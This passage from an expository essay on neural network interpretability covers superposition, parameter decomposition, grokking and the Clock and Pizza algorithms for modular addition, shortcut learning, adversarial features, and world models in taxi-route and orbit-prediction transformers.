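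In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed the loss instead. With squared error, their network still computed only half of the 100 functions. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, it computed all of them about equally well.

The exponent matters because it can change which set of errors gives the lower total. Suppose a network can either make an error of 0 on one output and 1 on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried five exponents above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to sharing.

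They also found that the network does this by giving each input strong positive weights to between five and seven neurons, which act as the input's code. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs, and the output weights detect these codes. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. Interference remains, and the network reduces its effect by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

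This network is an encouraging case for interpretability. Given the list of codes, three numbers are enough to rebuild it with a loss only 1.13 times the original's: one value for weights within a code, one for all other input weights, and a scale for the output. The codes are close to arbitrary. Randomly generated codes worked just as well, as long as they were all the same length, used every neuron about equally often and overlapped as little as possible. So there is no deeper reason why a given weight is large.

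It isn't clear which of these solutions language models resemble, because they train on cross-entropy and perform much more varied computations. Squared error doesn't always prevent networks from sharing neurons. In an experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition*, described by Shi and colleagues, a network trained to output absolute values shared neurons. One neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output and another lowered it again, so neither weight makes sense without the other. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' design.

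### Splitting the weights into components

If single weights are the wrong unit, we could look for larger ones. Parameter decomposition rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which measures its input along one direction and produces output along another.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

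- one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which responds to inputs along (1, 1)
- one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which responds to inputs along (1, −1)

For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so we need only the first. We could also split the matrix into its two columns, but then we would need both components for the input (1, 1). If the network's inputs usually lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split describes its behaviour with fewer components per input.

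Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. In small networks with known circuits, APD recovered the intended parts, including some that were in superposition or spanned several layers. However, one of the test cases was the network with 50 neurons, so the researchers had misunderstood what they were trying to recover there.

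A second method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It splits the network's weights into pieces and learns which ones matter by randomly weakening them. Each piece is rank-one and lies within a single weight matrix, so a circuit that needs several pieces has to be put back together afterwards. In the toy networks the researchers knew which pieces belonged together, but they left a general method for grouping them to later work. According to Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the newest version of the method, earlier work of this kind also identified induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial copying task.

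The newest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies to a real language model. VPD requires that components marked as unnecessary for an input can be removed in any combination, including the most damaging one. The two useless neurons added to the distance network earlier show why this matters. They cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing only one would ruin the output. A method that only removed unnecessary parts together would mark both neurons as unnecessary, so the reader would not see them.

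The language model has four layers and about 67 million parameters. It was the largest model that parameter decomposition had reached by late 2026, but researchers routinely apply sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only about 6,500 to 7,000 of these were in use after training, and this number hardly changed when training started with half or four times as many pieces. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active units grew with the number available. The stable count is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network and not just the method's settings. VPD also works on attention layers, where a single piece can involve several heads.

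An accompanying post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as more or less ready for large models that people care about. That seems optimistic to me, because the decomposition doesn't fully meet its central requirement. A deliberate search of 320 steps found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the model's output. Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no independent audit of the method.

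The assumption that circuits add up in the weights may also be wrong. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that doubles two features. If the features share one dimension in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Treating each doubling as a separate circuit with a weight of 2, and adding the two, would give a weight of 4. One can call the shared weight a single component here, but that is less natural when two circuits share only some of their weights.

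Removing interference weights was a large part of the reason for trying parameter decomposition, but it is also unknown whether the method can do this. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has tested it on a network in which both the useful connections and the interference are known.

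## How networks with the same outputs compute them differently

Even a perfect account of one network's weights may not apply to a second network that gives the same outputs. Some differences between such networks are trivial, such as reordered neurons or rotated activations, but networks can also reach the same answers by different steps. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic and logic, where researchers can sometimes work out the whole computation.

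### A network that learned to add on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because 14 is 2 more than 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. The network reads two numbers between 0 and 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

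The network soon memorised the training questions, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the test questions. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

By then the network had learned a general rule, since it could answer almost 9,000 questions it had never seen. But its weights look nothing like a rule for addition. It represents each of the 113 numbers by a vector of 128 entries, so the first table of weights, which holds these vectors, alone contains 14,464 weights.

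Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, made the breakthrough when he noticed that activations inside such a network rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. The standard tool for such patterns is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were at all strong in the table of vectors, and the later parts of the network used only five of those.

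### The sine and cosine algorithm

For each frequency, the network places the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the frequency. The network stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then finds the angle of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

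Finally, it scores each possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees (cosine −0.5, sine −0.87) and 6 is at 180 degrees (cosine −1, sine 0). For 8 + 6, the first two identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

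On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from circles at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because each circle puts different answers next to the right one. For example, the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but if all five circles count equally, its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

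Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each made of sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3%.

They could then go back and find out when the network had learned the rule. They removed the five frequencies from its scores and measured the loss on the training questions:

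- Until epoch 1,400, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising without the rule.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network's answers increasingly depended on the rule.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the test loss dropped late because the remaining memorisation added noise that interfered with the rule. So for thousands of epochs, the network gave the same answers to its training questions while how it computed them changed.

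### Choosing the right waves

Fourier analysis worked because it suits addition, but it can fail on a closely related task. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but the same analysis found that they used all the frequencies, which suggested that they had learned something less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the waves chosen for the analysis.

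Multiplication turns into addition if we replace each number with an exponent. With 7 as the modulus, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the waves run along the exponents instead of the numbers, the network's table of vectors becomes sparse, and its neurons fall into groups with one frequency each.

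The weights were the same in both analyses. Mathematicians already had a suitable transform for each of these tasks, and the researchers had to recognise which one to use. No such transform is known for deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They call the one above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, and both solved the task. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock, while one with its attention fixed to weight every position equally learned the Pizza.

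Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on circles. The Clock then has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The Pizza only has to average the two points, which gives their midpoint. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, and doubling also gives 60. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on a line that contains the midpoints of all pairs with this sum.

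A network can double an angle t with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for neurons, and the distance network from earlier computes one with just two of them. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which has nothing to do with the answer. On a single circle with 12 numbers, the correct answer 2 gets these scores:

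| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no information about the sum. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not nearly opposite on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

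The extra factor also makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The researchers then trained many networks whose attention mixed the ordinary pattern with the fixed one. Networks with more of the ordinary pattern learned the Clock, and those with less learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed more of the ordinary pattern to learn the Clock.

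Most of the networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular vectors. The threshold was strict, so some of the others may have partly used circles. But some had vectors that formed a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, which the researchers left for later study. If they had trained only one network, they might have concluded that every network adds like a clock.

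### Two networks that draw the same skull

Images have no known rule to look for, as arithmetic does, but people can see everything a small image network does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so its activations form a picture too.

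The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated their networks to produce the next generation. Nobody set out to make a skull. To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Its image looks the same as the original. The two networks have the same neurons and activation functions and differ only in their weights.

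In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures are symmetrical from an early layer on, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures form a disorderly patchwork, and no layer before the output shows the two halves of the skull as symmetrical.

Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a way that had no clear meaning. They picked these examples to show each network at its best, and also published the full set.

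They call the trained network's internal representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network uses several disconnected parts to handle one idea, such as separate parts for the left and right halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing someone's hair colour also changes the trees behind them.

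You can't tell from a network's outputs whether its computation is fractured. Suppose a network outputs |x|, the horizontal distance from the middle of a picture. It could compute x² and take the square root, using the same steps on both sides. Or it could use ReLU(x) on the right and ReLU(−x) on the left. The outputs are identical, but in the second version changing one weight can alter the left side alone.

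Inspecting single neurons could miss orderly features in the trained network if those features were rotated, each spread across many neurons. The researchers therefore also looked at the activations along other axes and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. Training with ReLU neurons led to the same kind of disorder, as did training on two other Picbreeder images.

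It is much less certain that these findings extend to language models. Each network had only one picture to learn, and the training data included every pixel, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation to new examples. It is also unclear why the evolved network was tidy. Evolution started with tiny networks and enlarged them gradually, and people chose which images survived. Symmetry appeared long before the skull did. When researchers in an earlier study used the same evolutionary method to reproduce a chosen image, they got larger networks than the originals, so the lack of a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

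Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but failed all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They interpret this as a sign of two separate counting mechanisms. GPT-4 gets such questions right, which could mean that it has one mechanism or several that all work. As the skull example shows, correct outputs can't reveal which is true. They present their idea as a hypothesis and acknowledge that more data or a process like grokking might merge the separate mechanisms.

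### Thousands of explanations for one network

The networks with different mechanisms described so far also had different weights, but even a single network can have several incompatible explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

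XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The researchers used two methods to look for such explanations.

In the first, they began with the circuit, testing every part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical operations and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

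The numbers are this high partly because one neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If we count everything above 0.2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 0.6, it copies the first input. With a cutoff of 1.2, it computes AND. When later neurons can also be read in several ways, the number of combinations grows quickly.

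In the second approach, they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. To test a match, they replaced some activations with those from another input (an interchange intervention) and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

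These results arise partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so many wrong explanations can pass by luck. The interpretations also had to be logical operations with two values, which forces a cutoff on activations that vary continuously. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, each of which could rule out some explanations, but it also has vastly more circuits to consider. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so more complex inputs don't remove the problem by themselves.

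Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation. One response is to accept several explanations, provided that each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. This may be enough for a particular engineering task, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the network takes, because the explanations contradict each other about those steps.

### Circuits of different sizes

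We can also compare networks by counting the units that carry a given piece of information. This count doesn't depend on the order of the units. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, with six hidden units each. After each digit in a string of zeros and ones, the network reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

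The researchers used interchange interventions to find which units store whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For example, one copy of the network reads 110, which has an even number of ones, and another reads 100, which has an odd number. They replace the activations of a few units in the first copy with those from the second, and the first copy then reads 010. If those units store whether the count is even or odd, the network now outputs "even", as it would after reading 100 and then 010. Without the replacement, it would output "odd".

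Every combination of units was tested on all 512 cases of this kind. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one.

The exact sizes depend on the 90% threshold. Between two saved versions of one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three because a three-unit set's success rate crossed the threshold, although the network's accuracy was 100% in both versions. Size is also weak evidence about the algorithm, because two networks could use the same rule but store its result in different numbers of units, or use different rules with three units each.

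He and colleagues found similar differences in language models. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and must complete it with "Mary". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer at the same threshold, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In a newer family of models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters used two heads to recall a country's capital, while a smaller and a larger model each used three.

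The researchers also prove more generally that, for any recurrent network and any number of steps, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs after that many steps. Comparing inputs and outputs at that step therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. In the pair they studied, however, recording a single internal unit was enough to identify the right network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

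### Do networks become more alike?

Other researchers emphasise how similar networks are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data move towards a shared representation of the world as they get better. Kumar and colleagues cite it as an example of the optimism they question.

The evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing which inputs different networks represent similarly. For example, we can give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, we list the ten others with the closest activation vectors in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. The lists tend to overlap more for larger and better models. Unrelated lists would overlap by about 1%, so even a modest overlap can be evidence of shared structure, even though most of the neighbours differ.

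Rotating a layer doesn't change which vectors are close together, so this comparison avoids the problem of matching neurons. But it doesn't measure what later layers do with the vectors. A Clock network and a Pizza network that use the same circles have the same neighbours in their first layer, so they would get a perfect score for that layer even though they add differently. Two Clock networks can get a low score if they use different frequencies. On a circle with frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 112, while with frequency 14 they are 8 and 105.

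Modular addition is an extreme case because every frequency suits the task equally well. Photographs and text constrain a network's representations more. Dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble bridges, and representing that similarity is useful in any good model. So it is plausible that large models represent the same things as similar but compute with them differently. Kumar and colleagues say that training on more examples might unify a network's internals, or might just produce more fractured internals with a lower loss.

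Some evidence also suggests that the algorithms themselves converge. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise, to add numbers presented as images. This model too grokked the task and combined waves using the same trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks implement versions of one abstract algorithm.

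That algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which remainders identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors the way 15 can be split into 3 and 5, but each circle still narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together leave only one.

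This explains why both kinds of network need several circles, and it would be a useful starting point for studying a new network on this task. It leaves out the factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs, so we can't use it to work out which sums are hardest for a particular network.

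## Why accuracy on familiar data does not show that a network uses human concepts

Clock and Pizza networks work differently, but both compute the rule for modular addition. A network can also answer correctly without computing the intended rule, by relying on something else in the data that correlates with the right answer. If two cues give the same answer on all data from the training source, a test set from that source can't show which one the network uses. The network may therefore be using a cue that people have never noticed instead of the one they consider the point of the task.

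### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and defined a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training images were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network was accurate on new images with the same layout. But it classified stars in the moons' corners as moons, so it had learned to use position instead of shape.

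They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker in the image. Suppose two hospitals each supply half the data, and 80% of the X-rays from the first show pneumonia but only 10% of those from the second do. A network that always answers "pneumonia" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second is right 85% of the time, both on training images and on test images from the same hospitals, without using any sign of disease.

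Shortcuts like these are easy to understand once someone finds them, but a researcher who tests only on familiar data can miss them. If the stars in a dataset always appear in the same corner, a neuron that detects position can be active on every star in the test set. The researcher would probably label it "star", and no image from that source would contradict the label. Only an image with a star in a different corner would reveal the mistake.

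### Learning from labels that look wrong

Some cues that networks use are hard for people to see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, although people still recognise the original class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often change cues that do predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes.

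*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses "feature" for any number that can be computed from an image, whether or not a network encodes it. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after every image is changed, within a set limit, to make f as misleading as possible. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

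CIFAR10 images, for example, consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every dog photograph contains a fixed pattern that shifts each number up or down by 0.005, and every cat photograph contains the opposite pattern. If each number also varies independently by about 0.1, the shift in any one of them is invisible. But we can add up all the numbers' deviations from their averages, after flipping the sign of those that the dog pattern lowers. The total is about 15 for dogs and −15 for cats, give or take 5.5, so its sign identifies the class 99.7% of the time. Changing each number by 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps, turns the dog pattern into the cat pattern.

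Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain cues like this:

1. They trained a network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR10 in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a new class for each training image. In one version the choice was random. In another, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a deer and every dog became a frog.
3. They altered each image in 100 small steps to make the network classify it as the new class. The limit on the total change allowed a typical change of about 0.009 per number, or roughly two steps of brightness.
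4. They labelled the altered image with its new class. To a person, the result looked like a photograph of a cat with the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird". The accuracy on normal test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
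|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR10. The last row is the most surprising, because the visible content of those training images predicted their labels perfectly. A network that relied on that content would call normal cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the alterations.

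Two replies limit this conclusion. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust cues that the alterations also changed slightly. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and new networks could not learn to classify images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist, but their argument only requires that useful non-robust features exist too.

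They also tried to remove the non-robust cues. They took a network that resisted adversarial examples because it had been trained on them, and altered unrelated images until they produced nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer as the original photographs. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under a mild attack, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original photographs. Most of the ten-point loss on normal images probably came from the way they made the training images, not from removing non-robust cues. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy was still only 87.7% on normal images, and it was 0.8% under attack.

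A cue that nobody can see may still have a clear description, like the dog pattern above. Ilyas and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no explanation can be both faithful to a network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. People may also have some sense of what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images. This does not show that they could describe the cue.

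### Fooling a network through interference

A network that uses only familiar concepts could still be easy to fool if it stores them along overlapping directions, so adversarial examples don't always mean that a network relies on strange cues. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) explains how this overlap can make a network vulnerable.

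Suppose a network receives three numbers, which measure the evidence for classes A, B and C, and must pick the class with the most evidence. It stores this evidence in a two-dimensional vector, along the directions (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.71, −0.71) for C, and scores each class by the dot product of that vector with the class's direction.

| Evidence for A, B, C | Stored as | Scores for A, B, C | Answer |
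|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.50, 0.60, −0.07 | B |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | (0.57, 0.53) | 0.57, 0.53, 0.03 | A |

B has the most evidence in both rows. The rows differ only by a little extra evidence for C, but this changes the network's output to A, because C's direction overlaps positively with A's and negatively with B's.

In general, the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes each input in proportion to

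v · (wk − wj)

where v is the direction along which the network stores that input, and wj and wk are the directions it uses to score the two classes. In an artificial task of this kind, attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. Random changes scored 0.

Three controls support the explanation, at least in the artificial task. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight. The researchers also varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. Separately trained networks arranged their directions differently when there was no such pattern, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the networks shared a strong pattern, their arrangements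 were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

Image classifiers gave a less clear result. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the final scores and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects, such as a lower score for "horse" when the attack turned a truck into a car. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. But the networks were about equally easy to fool:

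| Dimensions | Accuracy on normal images | With blur, noise and similar damage | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on damaged images rose with accuracy on normal ones while accuracy under attack hardly changed, so vulnerability to attacks is not just a result of the network being weak. But the table also shows that widening the layer barely protected the network, so something else must make the widest version vulnerable, perhaps interference in earlier layers or non-robust cues in the photographs. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

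*Toy Models of Superposition* had already found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but did not confidently extend this result to networks used in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how the effect could build up in a deep network, where false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. Both accounts may be right. Interference explains how familiar concepts can produce strange errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why a network can learn to recognise normal cats from photographs that look mislabelled.

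### Taxi routes without a consistent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to test the common assumption that a language model that predicts sequences well must represent whatever produced them. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

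The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

A network's ability to make legal moves is weak evidence that it has an internal map of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players just fill the board. Every move is legal until some column is full, so a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without storing anything about the board.

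Two proposed tests compare longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any list of turns that is legal after one is legal after the other. The compression score is the share of such pairs of routes for which the model accepts the same continuations. If the intersections or destinations differ, some continuations are legal after only one of the routes. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model identifies.

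| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. These maps included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the random-walk model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. So the model's errors were not just random deviations from a correct map.

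To test the effect of detours, the researchers set a fixed probability that each turn the model chose would be replaced by its least probable legal turn. For the model trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance reduced it to 6%. The model trained on random walks produced valid routes much more often when detours were added. Shortest routes contain few odd turns, so a model trained on them gets little practice at continuing after one.

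Later work questions how much this evidence reveals about the models' internals. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that a map drawn from a model's outputs could look incoherent either because the model's internal map is incoherent or because the model has a good map but faulty mechanisms for locating itself and choosing a route. The high probe scores make the second explanation credible. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with 48 layers instead of 12 and about the same number of weights, and found that the extra depth substantially improved performance. It also changed the test routes so that they didn't require longer planning than the training routes did. Some of the original failures may therefore be due to shallow networks or poor planning, although the original models did fail after detours, whatever the cause.

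### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems.

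The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it had organised its knowledge around masses, distances and forces, it should have learned to do this from a few examples. It was trained on 1% of the true forces for our solar system and predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The force should be proportional to

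m1 m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 m1)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The test may be harder than it looks, because the sequences contained almost no information about the planet's mass, which the model needed to calculate the force. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass, and the simulation ignored forces between planets. The missing information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, since distance is easy to work out from the positions. But a search for formulas will return one even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the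 strange formulas may not be rules that the network uses.

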